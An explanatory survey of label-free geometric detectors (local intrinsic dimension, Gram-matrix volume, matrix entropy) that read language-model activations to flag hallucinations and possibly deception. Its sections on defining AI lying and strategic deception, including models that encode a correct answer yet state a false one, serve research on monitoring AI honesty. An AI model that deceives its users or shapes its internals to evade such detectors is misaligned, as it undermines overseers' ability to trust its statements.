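# Label-free geometric signals in language model activations for detecting hallucination and deception

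## What the detectors measure and how they are judged

Label-free geometric detection methods judge whether a language model's answer deserves trust. A language model computes a long list of numbers for every piece of text it reads or writes, and these methods treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. They then measure properties of the points, such as how widely they spread or how many directions they occupy. The methods are called label-free because they don't learn from examples marked true or false. Researchers mostly use them to catch hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements, and some hope to catch deception too. The methods need access to a model's internals, so most of the evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download. Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *D-Score* that needing this access limits their own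 detector.

### From an answer to a matrix

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks each token up in a table and finds a vector of $d$ numbers there, the token's embedding. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two parts of a layer: an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token's vector separately. Both blocks add their output to the vector instead of replacing it:

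$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a^{(\ell)} + f^{(\ell)}$$

Here $a^{(\ell)}$ is what attention adds at layer $\ell$, and $f^{(\ell)}$ is what the feed-forward block adds. The running total $h^{(\ell)}$ is the token's hidden state at that layer. "Activations" is a looser term for all such vectors. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for each possible next token.

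In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running total the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel between layers. Whatever one layer writes into it stays there unless a later layer deletes it, so some trace of uncertainty, or of an answer the model did not give, could plausibly remain in the middle of the network. They also point out that the individual coordinates have no special meaning, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behavior. Such a rotation leaves lengths, angles, distances and singular values unchanged, which makes them natural things to measure.

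In models of around 7 billion parameters, $d$ is roughly 4,000. In Llama-3.3-70B it is 8,192, according to *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026). An answer of $m$ tokens becomes an $m \times d$ matrix at each layer, with one row per token. A 20-token answer from Llama-3.3-70B yields 80 such matrices, each 20 by 8,192. Twenty rows can span at most 20 directions, so the length of an answer limits some geometric scores whether or not the answer is true. Raimondi and colleagues note this limit for their own score and suggest that users may need to calibrate the score separately for texts of different lengths.

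Detectors use the matrix differently. Some, such as D-Score, keep all of it. Hussain and Kantarcioglu average its rows into one vector, while Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, keep only the last token's row. When each answer is a single vector, researchers can stack the vectors from many answers into a new matrix with one row per answer instead of one per token. "Singular values of the hidden states" can therefore refer to either kind of matrix, depending on the paper.

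Label-free detectors are usually compared with supervised probes. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) describes the simplest version, which multiplies one hidden state $u$ by a weight vector $w$ and applies a sigmoid to get a probability, $\hat{p} = \sigma(w^\top u)$. The probe learns $w$ from answers labeled as hallucinated or not, whereas a label-free detector has to find its direction, or some other summary of the hidden states, without those labels.

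### Four ways to answer one question

Wu, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, use one question to illustrate the cases a detector might need to separate: which company developed the first commercial microprocessor? The answer is Intel. They imagine asking it three times on its own, and three times after a remark that the user has always been loyal to AMD, a rival chip maker.

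| Case | Plain question | After the remark about AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Guess about an unknown fact | Fairchild, Intel, IBM | AMD, Qualcomm, NVIDIA |
| Confident mistake | AMD, AMD, AMD | AMD, AMD, AMD |
| Lie | Intel, Intel, Intel | AMD, AMD, AMD |
| True answer | Intel, Intel, Intel | Intel, Intel, Intel |

The same reply, "AMD", could come from any of the first three rows. A benchmark that only marks answers right or wrong counts all three as hallucination, in the broad sense of a false or unsupported statement whatever its cause. *Can LLMs Lie?* (Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) uses the word more narrowly, for unintentional falsehoods, and treats lying separately.

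The cause of an error affects what a hidden-state signal can detect. If the model is guessing, its repeated answers should vary, but a confident mistake may leave no signal to find. Raimondi and colleagues distinguish false claims that conflict with information the model represents from those where it has no such information, and they aim their detector only at the first kind. As a rough check, they asked Llama-3-8B directly whether each text contained a hallucination, then dropped the hallucinated texts it failed to flag. Detection rose from 0.67 to 0.73 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The change is in the expected direction, but only 118 texts remained, and the detector still missed many errors that the model could identify when asked.

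### What would establish deception

Wu and colleagues, adapting a definition from psychology, define deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the speaker considers false. To show that a model has deceived someone, a researcher needs evidence of what the model believes, that its statement conflicts with that belief, and that the statement was meant to mislead. A score computed from the hidden states of one answer might give evidence of the conflict between belief and statement, but it is hard to see how it could show the intent to mislead.

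A model's beliefs are difficult to establish. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask the model about a proposition three times in neutral prompts, add two indirect questions if the proposition has a yes-or-no answer, and record "no belief" when the replies conflict. They then compare the belief with what the model says under pressure to lie. For intent, they rely on scenarios written so that a false statement would plausibly mislead somebody, and do not check each case.

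Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that such procedures produce labels good enough to test a detector, because a prompt can change the belief it was supposed to leave alone. When they told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. They argue that its false statements about itself were better described as honest.

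To show why intent is hard to establish, Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens doors. Watching what it does when its owner is plainly sceptical would reveal more. The equivalent test for a language model is to vary what the listener appears to believe and see whether the model adjusts its statements accordingly. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks examples of strategic deception that have passed this kind of scrutiny, and without them nobody can confirm that a detector works on strategic deception.

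Some experiments therefore use a weaker definition of a lie: a false statement by a model that represents the true answer internally. Deception is instructed if the model was told to lie, as when Huan and colleagues tell a model to lie and then ask it for the capital of Australia, and spontaneous if it was not. *LLMs Know More than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model may encode the correct answer and still consistently generate a wrong one. That would count as a lie under the weaker definition, though it could equally be a failure of retrieval with no purpose behind it.

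Even a perfect lie detector would miss false statements that the system believes. *Truthful AI* (2021) gives the example of a deluded system, which could make many such statements and pass a test for mismatch between statement and belief every time. The confident mistake in the table is an error of this kind.

### Why researchers want to do without labels

Labels improve detection. Lee and colleagues found that plain logistic regression on labelled hidden states scored 0.952 on the same scale of 0.5 to 1.0, using ready-made answers across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. Researchers give up labels for reasons other than accuracy.

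One reason to avoid labels is that they are expensive to produce. Du, Xiao and Li (2024), in *HaloScope*, note that people have to check large numbers of answers by hand, and repeat the work as models and their outputs change. For some questions, nobody can check the answer. *Truthful AI* suggests lie detection for such cases, where systems communicate ideas beyond human reach. A probe trained on labels may also learn something peculiar to its training set. Orgad and colleagues found that trained error detectors fail to generalise across datasets. Lee and colleagues add the geometric reason that the direction separating true from false answers in one dataset is close to perpendicular to the direction that does so in another.

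None of this implies that label-free scores transfer any better, and measuring how well they work still requires labelled answers. Researchers could compute label-free scores for questions whose answers humans cannot check, but they could not verify those scores.

The term "label-free" covers three degrees of independence from labels. In the strictest, a fixed formula turns hidden states into a number, and nothing is fitted. One such formula is EigenScore, the average log eigenvalue of the covariance between the hidden states of several sampled answers.

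Some methods are label-free in a looser sense, because they fit a detector to unlabelled text. HaloScope collects a mix of true and false answers from a model and finds the directions along which their hidden states vary most. It treats answers whose hidden states lie far along those directions as probable hallucinations, then trains a classifier on these guessed labels.

The loosest methods are label-free only in name. Their formulas use no labels, but researchers use labels to choose the layer, the threshold, or whether a high or low score counts as bad. *HaloScope* is one of these methods, since Du and colleagues chose the layer, the number of directions and the cut-off using 100 validation questions. The choice of layer mattered a lot. With LLaMA-2-7b-chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the method scored 0.786 at the chosen layer and 0.658 when they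 summed the scores over all layers. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) similarly uses a balanced validation set to set a spectral-score threshold for every layer, then keeps the layer that did best.

Agreeing on one layer for all models doesn't solve the problem, because the best layer differs between models. Lee and colleagues' supervised probes worked best at layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in Mistral-7B and 18 in Qwen2.5-7B.

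### AUROC

Nearly every paper in the field reports its results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad answer above a randomly chosen good one.

AUROC is the fraction of pairs of one bad and one good answer in which the detector gives the bad answer the higher suspicion score, with ties counting as half. Suppose five bad answers score 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3, and five good ones score 6, 4, 2, 1 and 0, which makes 25 pairs. The bad answers at 9, 8 and 7 each outscore all five good ones, which accounts for 15 pairs. The one at 5 outscores four good answers and the one at 3 outscores three, so the total is 22 and the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. Calculating AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, and the result would be the same if there were ten times as many good answers with the same distribution of scores.

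If someone misreads the same numbers as trust, so that high means good, the detector ranks only 3 of the 25 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.12. Reversing the sign of the scores restores the AUROC to 0.88. A useless detector has an AUROC near 0.5, so a value far below that means the score is informative but its sign is reversed.

However, one needs labels to know when to reverse a detector's sign. In Du and colleagues' comparisons on OPT-6.7b, EigenScore scored 0.701 on TriviaQA and 0.418 on TruthfulQA. Reversing the sign would raise the TruthfulQA score to 0.582 but lower the TriviaQA score to 0.299. The TruthfulQA test also had only about 200 questions, so 0.418 is not far outside what chance could produce.

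A detector with no real skill can appear to work if the researcher chooses its settings after seeing the results. For example, if a score is pure noise and is computed at 32 layers on 50 good and 50 bad answers, each layer's AUROC will typically differ from 0.5 by about 0.06. If the layers were independent, and the researcher could pick both the layer and the sign afterwards, the best AUROC would usually be around 0.63. Real layers resemble their neighbours, so the inflation is smaller, and it disappears if the researcher chooses the layer and sign on separate data. Still, Raimondi and colleagues report the best-performing layer for each model, and their AUROCs range from 0.57 to 0.67. They say that their score is robust to the choice of layer, but also that anyone deploying it should fix the layer in advance.

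AUROC can also make a detector look more useful than it is in practice. D-Score reached an AUROC of 0.67 with Llama-3-8B on FAVA-Annotation, a collection of model-written texts with marked errors. At a threshold that wrongly flagged about 5% of the texts without errors, it caught 18% of the texts with errors.

### Whose answer the model is processing

In teacher forcing, a researcher gives a model a ready-made answer and records the model's hidden states as it processes the answer. In free generation, the model writes its own answer, and someone judges it afterwards. Hussain and Kantarcioglu use "teacher-forced" only for benchmarks whose prompts contain both a correct and a hallucinated answer.

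Feeding a model's own answer back through it reproduces the hidden states it had while writing, apart from rounding, because each hidden state in these models depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. Whether the model wrote the text therefore matters more than whether the states are recorded during or after writing. When a model processes someone else's false sentence, its hidden states may reflect how badly the sentence fits the information the model has stored. This misfit may be weaker or absent when the model wrote the sentence itself, because it assigned those words a high enough probability to generate them. Ready-made answers also carry the risk that the label can be inferred from their wording alone.

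Lee and colleagues deliberately used ready-made pairs to study the geometry without the shifts that generation introduces, and they limit their conclusions to that setting. The D-Score experiments also ran existing annotated texts through each model, while Du and colleagues tested on answers the models wrote themselves.

Free generation also has a weakness, because a person or program must grade each new answer and can make mistakes. Du and colleagues counted an answer as truthful when an automatic measure of its similarity to a reference answer exceeded 0.5. A correct answer in unusual words can score below that threshold, and a detector that classifies it as truthful is then marked wrong.

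## Intrinsic dimension

The intrinsic dimension of a set of points is the number of independent directions in which the points vary, however many coordinates each point has. For example, dust on a gently curved sheet of paper hanging in a room has an intrinsic dimension of two, because two numbers are enough to locate a speck on the sheet, even though it takes three to locate it in the room. The curve doesn't matter within patches small enough to be nearly flat.

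Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of a set of 698 images of an artificial face. Each image was 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 numbers, the same length as a hidden state in Llama-2-7B. Only the lighting and two angles of the head changed between images, and the estimate was 4.3. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, found that hidden states also have a low intrinsic dimension, only 1 to 3% of the number of coordinates, in six models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

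The dimension can differ from place to place, so researchers define a local version, the local intrinsic dimension or LID. Let $F(r)$ be the probability that a random data point falls within distance $r$ of a point $x$. Then

$$\mathrm{LID}(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)}$$

If $F(r)$ grows as $r^m$, the local intrinsic dimension (LID) equals $m$. With a finite number of points, we can't take the radius to zero, and the estimate depends on the radius we use. Levina and Bickel simulated strongly correlated data in five dimensions and found that 100 points look like a line, while 2,000 fill out the space around it. *Geometry-Guided Adversarial Prompt Detection via Curvature and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) states that the meaning of LID also depends heavily on the reference points used to measure distances.

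### Estimating dimension from distances

If the points around $x$ lie evenly over an $m$-dimensional patch, the expected number of neighbours within distance $t$ is $c\,t^m$, because the volume of a ball of radius $t$ grows as $t^m$. The constant $c$ depends on how densely the points lie. Doubling the radius multiplies the expected count by 4 in two dimensions and by 1,024 in ten, so in ten dimensions almost all the neighbours within a ball are close to its edge. The distances from a point to its neighbours can therefore be used to estimate the dimension.

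Levina and Bickel treat the neighbours as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur independently at some rate, with distance in place of time. As the radius grows, new neighbours appear at the rate $\lambda(t) = c\,m\,t^{m-1}$, the derivative of the expected count. If $N$ neighbours lie within radius $R$, at distances $Q_1, \dots, Q_N$, the log-likelihood is

$$L = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log\left(c\,m\,Q_j^{\,m-1}\right) - c\,R^m$$

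Setting the derivative with respect to $c$ to zero gives $N = cR^m$. Doing the same for $m$ gives $N/m + \sum_j \log Q_j = cR^m \log R$. Putting $N$ in place of $cR^m$ and rearranging leaves

$$\frac{N}{m} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \log\frac{R}{Q_j}$$

It's usually more convenient to fix the number of neighbours, $T$, and let the radius be the distance to the $T$-th. That neighbour contributes $\log 1 = 0$, so Levina and Bickel drop it. The estimate is then one divided by the average of the remaining logarithms:

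$$m = \frac{T-1}{\log(Q_T/Q_1) + \log(Q_T/Q_2) + \dots + \log(Q_T/Q_{T-1})}$$

Here are two cases with $T = 5$:

| Distances to the five nearest neighbours | $\log(Q_5/Q_j)$ for the first four | Average | Estimated $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 1.8, 2.0 | 0.693, 0.511, 0.288, 0.105 | 0.399 | 2.5 |
| 1.7, 1.8, 1.9, 1.95, 2.0 | 0.163, 0.105, 0.051, 0.025 | 0.086 | 11.6 |

The fifth neighbour is equally far away in both rows. In the second row, the other four are almost as far away as the fifth, as they would be in a space with many dimensions, so the estimate is much higher. The estimate depends only on the ratios between the distances, so multiplying every distance by ten would not change it.

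Five neighbours are far too few for a reliable estimate. Levina and Bickel derive an approximate variance of $m^2/(T-3)$ for $T$ neighbours, so the estimate of 2.5 has a standard deviation of about 1.8, and the estimate of 11.6 has one of about 8.2. With 20 neighbours the standard deviation falls to 24% of $m$, and with 500 it would be 4.5% if the points were spread evenly over such a large neighbourhood. A hallucination detector needs a separate estimate for each answer, so it can't reduce the noise by averaging over a whole dataset, as Levina and Bickel do.

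### LID as a hallucination detector

Yin, Srinivasa and Chang (2024), in *Characterizing Truthfulness in Large Language Model Generations with Local Intrinsic Dimension*, proposed that false answers have a higher local intrinsic dimension (LID) than true ones. They had Llama-2 models answer 2,000 questions from each of four datasets and recorded the hidden state of each answer's last token. They estimated each answer's LID from the distances to its 500 nearest neighbours within the batch, and treated answers with a higher LID as more likely to be false.

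To choose a layer, they add up the LIDs of all the answers at each layer, find the layer where the total peaks, and use the one after it:

$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell \sum_{i=1}^{n} m\left(x_i^{(\ell)}\right) + 1$$

Applying this rule requires no labels, but Yin and colleagues arrived at it by noticing that detection performance followed the dimension curve with a delay of one or two layers. They noticed this on the same four datasets they used for testing, so labels had some influence on the design.

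Yin and colleagues also corrected the estimator for uneven density and curvature, using a method from *Geometry-Aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Gomtsyan, Mokrov and colleagues, 2019). The method computes the plain estimate for a range of neighbourhood sizes, fits a polynomial to the estimates as a function of radius, and takes its value at radius zero. It repeats the calculation on resampled copies of the data to find which estimates are noisy, and gives those less weight in the fit. For 1,000 points from a 50-dimensional normal distribution, the correction raised the estimate from 27 to 50. It improved hallucination detection only slightly, raising Yin and colleagues' average AUROC from 0.737 to 0.746 on the 7B model and from 0.751 to 0.764 on the 13B.

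The strongest baseline was semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question and measures how much they differ in meaning. The table gives AUROC for the corrected LID and semantic entropy, with the model given either no examples ("zero-shot") or five worked examples ("5-shot") before answering.

| Test | LID, 7B | Semantic entropy, 7B | LID, 13B | Semantic entropy, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
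| CoQA, zero-shot | 0.767 | 0.690 | 0.772 | 0.758 |
| TydiQA, zero-shot | 0.738 | 0.705 | 0.759 | 0.740 |
| TriviaQA, zero-shot | 0.771 | 0.718 | 0.775 | 0.736 |
| HotpotQA, zero-shot | 0.708 | 0.664 | 0.749 | 0.708 |
| **Zero-shot average** | **0.746** | **0.694** | **0.764** | **0.736** |
| TriviaQA, 5-shot | 0.791 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.786 |
| HotpotQA, 5-shot | 0.729 | 0.728 | 0.769 | 0.781 |

These were good results for 2024, especially since LID needs only one answer per question and semantic entropy used ten. But LID's lead shrinks when the prompt includes examples. On 5-shot HotpotQA, it disappears for the 7B model and reverses for the 13B. With 2,000 answers, an AUROC of this size varies by about 0.01 by chance, so the 5-shot differences could be noise.

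Yin and colleagues counted an answer as true if its ROUGE-L score, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, was at least 0.5. LID still performed best on two of the datasets when they lowered the threshold to 0.3 or had another model judge whether the reference answer implied the generated answer.

One baseline, a classifier trained on 3,000 labelled answers, looks suspiciously weak. It averaged only 0.614 on the 7B model, well below LID. Supervised probes on hidden states usually do much better than this, so the gap is probably due more to that particular classifier than to labels being of little use.

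### Why a false answer might have more dimensions

Yin and colleagues propose that true answers have a low dimension because they resemble natural human language, which is highly structured. They suggest that when a model hallucinates, the text becomes a mixture of a human-written prompt and a model-written continuation, and that this mixture has a higher dimension than human text alone.

A correct answer is also a model-written continuation of a human prompt. The explanation therefore works only if a model's correct answers resemble human text more closely than its wrong answers do, which mixing alone doesn't guarantee.

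The first of two pieces of evidence is a comparison of wrong model answers on TriviaQA with the human-written reference answers. The reference answers had lower LIDs at every position, with a sharp drop near the end that the wrong answers lacked. The two groups differ both in who wrote them and in whether they are true, so the comparison can't show which difference explains the lower LIDs.

The second is a small experiment in which they gave the model the first half of a correct answer and let it finish. Asked who played the title role in the Flint films, the model had answered "John Cusack", with a LID of 5.05 at the last token. The correct answer, "James Coburn", had a LID of 4.79. Given "James", the model wrote "James Garner", and the LID rose to 6.98. The mixed answer also had the highest last-token LID in the other four examples they print. But all five mixed answers are wrong, and some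 are hardly answers ("ZIP PER1" for what the inventor of the zip fastener invented). Correct completions would have been a better test, because they would have separated the effect of mixing from the effect of error.

*Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (2023) reports that text from language models has a lower dimension on average than human text, and that the difference is consistent enough to detect machine writing. That study measures the dimension of each text separately, whereas Yin and colleagues compare last tokens across many answers, so the two findings don't strictly conflict. But the 2023 result still counts somewhat against the explanation that high dimension comes from the complexity of model-written text.

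### How local is a quarter of the batch?

Five hundred neighbours out of 2,000 points is a quarter of the data. In Levina and Bickel's derivation, the fraction of points in the neighbourhood shrinks to zero, and in their experiments they used 10 to 20 neighbours. Gomtsyan and colleagues also caution that the largest neighbourhood in their fit cannot be very large. Other studies of language models use much smaller fractions of the data. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 20 neighbours among at most 1,500 hidden states, or just over 1%, and *Less is More* (2025) uses 128 among 60,000, about 0.2%.

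Small neighbourhoods are hard to obtain in high dimensions. If 2,000 points fill a ten-dimensional ball evenly, a neighbourhood around the centre has to reach 87% of the way to the edge to include 500 of them, and 63% of the way to include just 20. If Yin and colleagues had used fewer neighbours, their estimates would have been far noisier and still not truly local.

Yin and colleagues varied the number of neighbours. Detection improved as the number grew and was best when the neighbourhood included nearly the whole batch. At that size the score is no longer local, so it is unclear what it measures.

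A high LID from a large neighbourhood may only mean that an answer is unlike the rest of the batch. If the five nearest neighbours of an answer's hidden state are at distances between 1.7 and 2.0, as in the second row of the worked example, the estimator returns 11.6 even if all the other answers lie along a single line. Isolation of this kind could still help to find errors, but it would be a different signal from the one in the theory.

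An answer's LID depends on the other answers in the batch, so it can change from one batch to another, and a user who has only one answer can't compute it. The reference answers need no labels, but their activations must come from the same model and layer.

Yin and colleagues tested this dependence by taking the neighbours from a different dataset. With the plain estimator on Llama-2-13B, AUROC on CoQA fell from 0.763 to 0.724 when the neighbours came from HotpotQA, while AUROC on TriviaQA rose from 0.748 to 0.765 with neighbours from TydiQA. The other changes fell between these two. HotpotQA, where the model got only a third of the questions right, was the worst source of neighbours for each of the other three datasets. This would be expected if the score detects answers that differ from mostly correct neighbours. However, the evidence for this explanation is weak, because TriviaQA has the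 most correct answers and wasn't the best source. All four datasets consist of short answers to factual questions, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen with a batch of essays or code.

### LID as a baseline in 2026

Later papers that use LID as a baseline report much lower scores for it. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran it on five question-answering datasets, choosing the layer by Yin and colleagues' rule. It averaged 0.530 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.558 on Mistral-7B-Instruct. On TriviaQA, it scored 0.499 with Llama-3.1 and 0.497 with Mistral, compared with an earlier 0.771 with Llama-2-7B.

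Some of the difference could come from the setup. The models are newer and instruction-tuned, and the labels come from exact matches and a language-model judge instead of word overlap. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also often kept generating text after it had answered, repeating or contradicting itself until it reached the 30-token limit, so the last token often had little to do with the answer. This hurt other methods too. Semantic entropy scored only 0.531 on that model, but rose to 0.749 when Wang and colleagues cut each answer off after its first sentence. LID rose only to 0.584, and to 0.563 on Mistral, so the extra text explains little of its poor performance. It seems unlikely that Wang and colleagues simply misread the method, since they thank Fan Yin for helpful discussions.

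*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports 0.51 to 0.58 for LID on TruthfulQA, even after choosing the sign of the score on the full dataset to favour LID. A method that used labels to find the relevant directions reached 0.78 to 0.94 on the same hidden states. The test was harsh on LID because it used only 20 neighbours, which makes the noise in a single estimate about 24% of its value. In Yin and colleagues' data, LID was higher for false answers than for true ones by about 15% on CoQA and a third on TriviaQA, so noise of that size would have obscured much of the difference. Yin and colleagues needed around 200 neighbours to match the best entropy methods.

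Neither comparison reproduces the 2024 experiment, and the original numbers may well be correct for Llama-2. But on a newer model, LID will probably score closer to 0.55 than to 0.75.

The idea that errors inflate dimension has more support in image generation. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that hallucinated images have higher LIDs than correct ones, and it estimates the LID without a reference batch. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. If one adds a tiny amount of noise to an image, the model can remove the part that pushes the image off the surface of plausible images, but not the part that moves it along the surface, because the result is another plausible image. The remaining error therefore gives the number of directions along the surface, which is the LID. This method depends strongly on adding little enough noise.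 Ordinary language models don't learn to remove noise from their hidden states, so the method can't be applied to them directly.

### The rise and fall of dimension across layers

In Llama-2-7B, Yin and colleagues found that the average local intrinsic dimension (LID) rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle and then falls. They call this shape a hunchback, after a similar finding in image networks. They suggest that the model first gathers information from the context and then condenses it to choose the next word.

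Wang and colleagues found that in newer models, dimension peaks in the middle layers and can peak again near the output, often at a higher value. They suspect that the middle peak reflects the meaning of the text and the late one reflects details of wording, which become important again as the model gets close to producing a token. If so, Yin and colleagues' rule has a serious weakness, because it relies on the highest point on the curve. On HotpotQA, TriviaQA and PsiLoQA, that point was often in a very late layer, but the layers that worked best for detection were in the middle.

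Wang and colleagues' alternative is the First Effective Peak of Intrinsic Dimension (FEPoID). They estimate the dimension at each layer from the ratio between each hidden state's distances to its second-nearest and nearest neighbours. (This is close to using Levina and Bickel's formula with $T = 2$ and pooling the whole dataset.) Starting from the earliest layer, they choose the first peak that is not part of a longer rise. They reject a peak if the dimension climbs steadily over the following layers, usually the next seven, and ends up higher than the peak.

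FEPoID chooses which layer to use, and this is the only label-free part of the method. To detect hallucinations, Wang and colleagues train a small neural network on that layer's hidden states, using 9,000 labelled answers for training and 1,000 for validation. The detector averaged 0.725 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.853 on Mistral-7B-Instruct, compared with 0.684 and 0.807 when they used the layer with the highest dimension instead. This suggests that the distinction between the two peaks is useful.

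FEPoID has a smaller advantage over the usual method, which is to train a probe at every layer and keep the one with the lowest validation loss. That method averaged 0.725 and 0.846 on the same tests. It did slightly better than FEPoID on the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, but clearly worse on summaries written by Mistral. Examining all the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct took about 10 seconds with FEPoID and about 30 with validation loss. Training a probe requires labels anyway, so for question answering FEPoID's practical benefit is mostly that it saves about 20 seconds.

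Dimension also changes during training, and studies disagree about the direction. When Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to follow instructions, average LID rose as accuracy improved, and both dipped temporarily at the same checkpoints. *Less is More* reports that fine-tuning RoBERTa, an older model that fills in missing words, on a set of dialogues lowered the local dimension of those dialogues and barely changed that of Wikipedia or Reddit text. In small models learning modular arithmetic, dimension fell as the models began to solve problems outside their training set.

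One study uses last tokens from a layer chosen for its high dimension, while the other uses tokens from all positions in the final layer, so both might be right. Either way, a LID threshold set before fine-tuning could easily be wrong afterwards.

### A prompt as a cloud of tokens

One can also estimate intrinsic dimension from the tokens of a single text, without a reference batch of other answers. Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* for 2,244 passages of 1,024 tokens each, using four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They treated each passage's 1,024 hidden states in a layer as a set of points, and the dimension of that set again peaked in the early to middle layers.

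Shuffling the tokens raised the peak in intrinsic dimension, and more thorough shuffling raised it further. Shuffling lowers the dimension in studies that compare only the last tokens of different prompts, as Yin and colleagues do. Viswanathan and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the tokens being compared. Tokens from a coherent passage share a subject, which keeps their dimension down to around 10, while last tokens from unrelated prompts have little in common and give values closer to 40. Results from one type of comparison therefore may not hold for the other.

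The dimension of a prompt's cloud also rises with the model's uncertainty. Viswanathan and colleagues measured each passage's average surprisal, the negative log of the probability the model gave to each actual next token. Passages with higher surprisal had higher dimension in all four models, starting from the early layers.

They trace the connection through the last step of the network. The final hidden states become next-token scores through a linear map, which should largely preserve dimension, and in Llama 3 8B the two log dimensions had a correlation of 0.98. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. To see why dimension might affect the entropy of those probabilities, Viswanathan and colleagues consider a toy case in which every possible distribution over $D$ tokens is equally likely. The expected entropy is then

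$$\langle S \rangle = \sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{1}{k} - 1 \approx \log D - 0.42$$

so having more directions available means more uncertainty about the next token. Real models follow this only loosely. The correlation between the log dimension of the scores and the average entropy was 0.6 in Llama 3 8B, and there is no general proof.

If dimension mostly reflects uncertainty, it will tend to miss confident mistakes, as other measures of uncertainty do.

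Viswanathan and colleagues used intrinsic dimension to detect malicious prompts and only suggested hallucination detection as a future use. They trained a classifier on labelled prompts, with the intrinsic dimension at each layer as input, and it was 90 to 94% accurate on three datasets. In one dataset, the harmless examples came from a general text collection and the attacks from elsewhere, so the classifier may partly have learned to tell the sources apart. For prompts of 100 to 200 tokens, its accuracy ranged from 60 to 89%, while a classifier that used the entropy of the model's intermediate predictions was at least 94% accurate.

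This method needs long texts, which is a serious obstacle to using it on short answers. Viswanathan and colleagues recommend about 500 tokens for a reliable estimate, while "The Popemobile", a reference answer in Yin and colleagues' data, has four tokens.

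## Volume and spectrum of a single answer

The dimension estimates described so far need either a batch of other answers or a text of several hundred tokens. Other scores need only one answer, which can be short. They measure how much space the answer's hidden states fill at one layer, or how far those states move from layer to layer. One forward pass, a single run of the text through the model, is enough to compute them all.

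### The Gram matrix

An answer's hidden states at one layer form an $m \times d$ matrix $H$, with one row per token. Its Gram matrix $G = HH^\top$ is the $m \times m$ table of dot products between these hidden states. The diagonal entries are squared lengths, and the off-diagonal entries also depend on the angles between the vectors. The eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_m$ of $G$ are the squares of the singular values of $H$. Each is the part of the hidden states' total squared length that lies along one direction.

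Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Check*, average the logarithms of the eigenvalues to get the hidden score:

$$\mathrm{HS} = \frac{1}{m}\log\det G = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\lambda_i$$

The determinant of $G$ is the squared volume of the slanted box whose edges are the $m$ vectors, so the score is high when the vectors are long and point in different directions. Sriramanan and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of hallucination, and they include the prompt's tokens as well as the answer's. (EigenScore averages log eigenvalues too, but across several sampled answers.)

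Matrix entropy uses the same eigenvalues but first converts them into shares of their total:

$$q_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_m}, \qquad \mathrm{ME} = q_1\log\frac{1}{q_1} + \dots + q_m\log\frac{1}{q_m}$$

It is zero when all the vectors lie along one line and reaches its maximum, $\log m$, when the eigenvalues are equal. Researchers had used it to study the information in hidden states. *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues, 2025) later tried it as a hallucination score.

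Suppose two answers have three tokens each, and every token's hidden state is a vector of length 1. The three vectors are nearly parallel in the first answer and nearly perpendicular to one another in the second.

| | Nearly parallel | Spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product of any two vectors | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Angle between them | 26° | 84° |
| Eigenvalues of $G$ | 2.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.2, 0.9, 0.9 |
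| Shares $q_i$ | 0.933, 0.033, 0.033 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
| Hidden score | −1.19 | −0.01 |
| Matrix entropy | 0.29 | 1.09 |

For the nearly parallel answer, the hidden score is $(\log 2.8 + 2\log 0.1)/3 = (1.03 - 4.61)/3 = -1.19$. The two small eigenvalues account for most of the score because the logarithm of a number near zero is large and negative. Matrix entropy depends much less on these eigenvalues.

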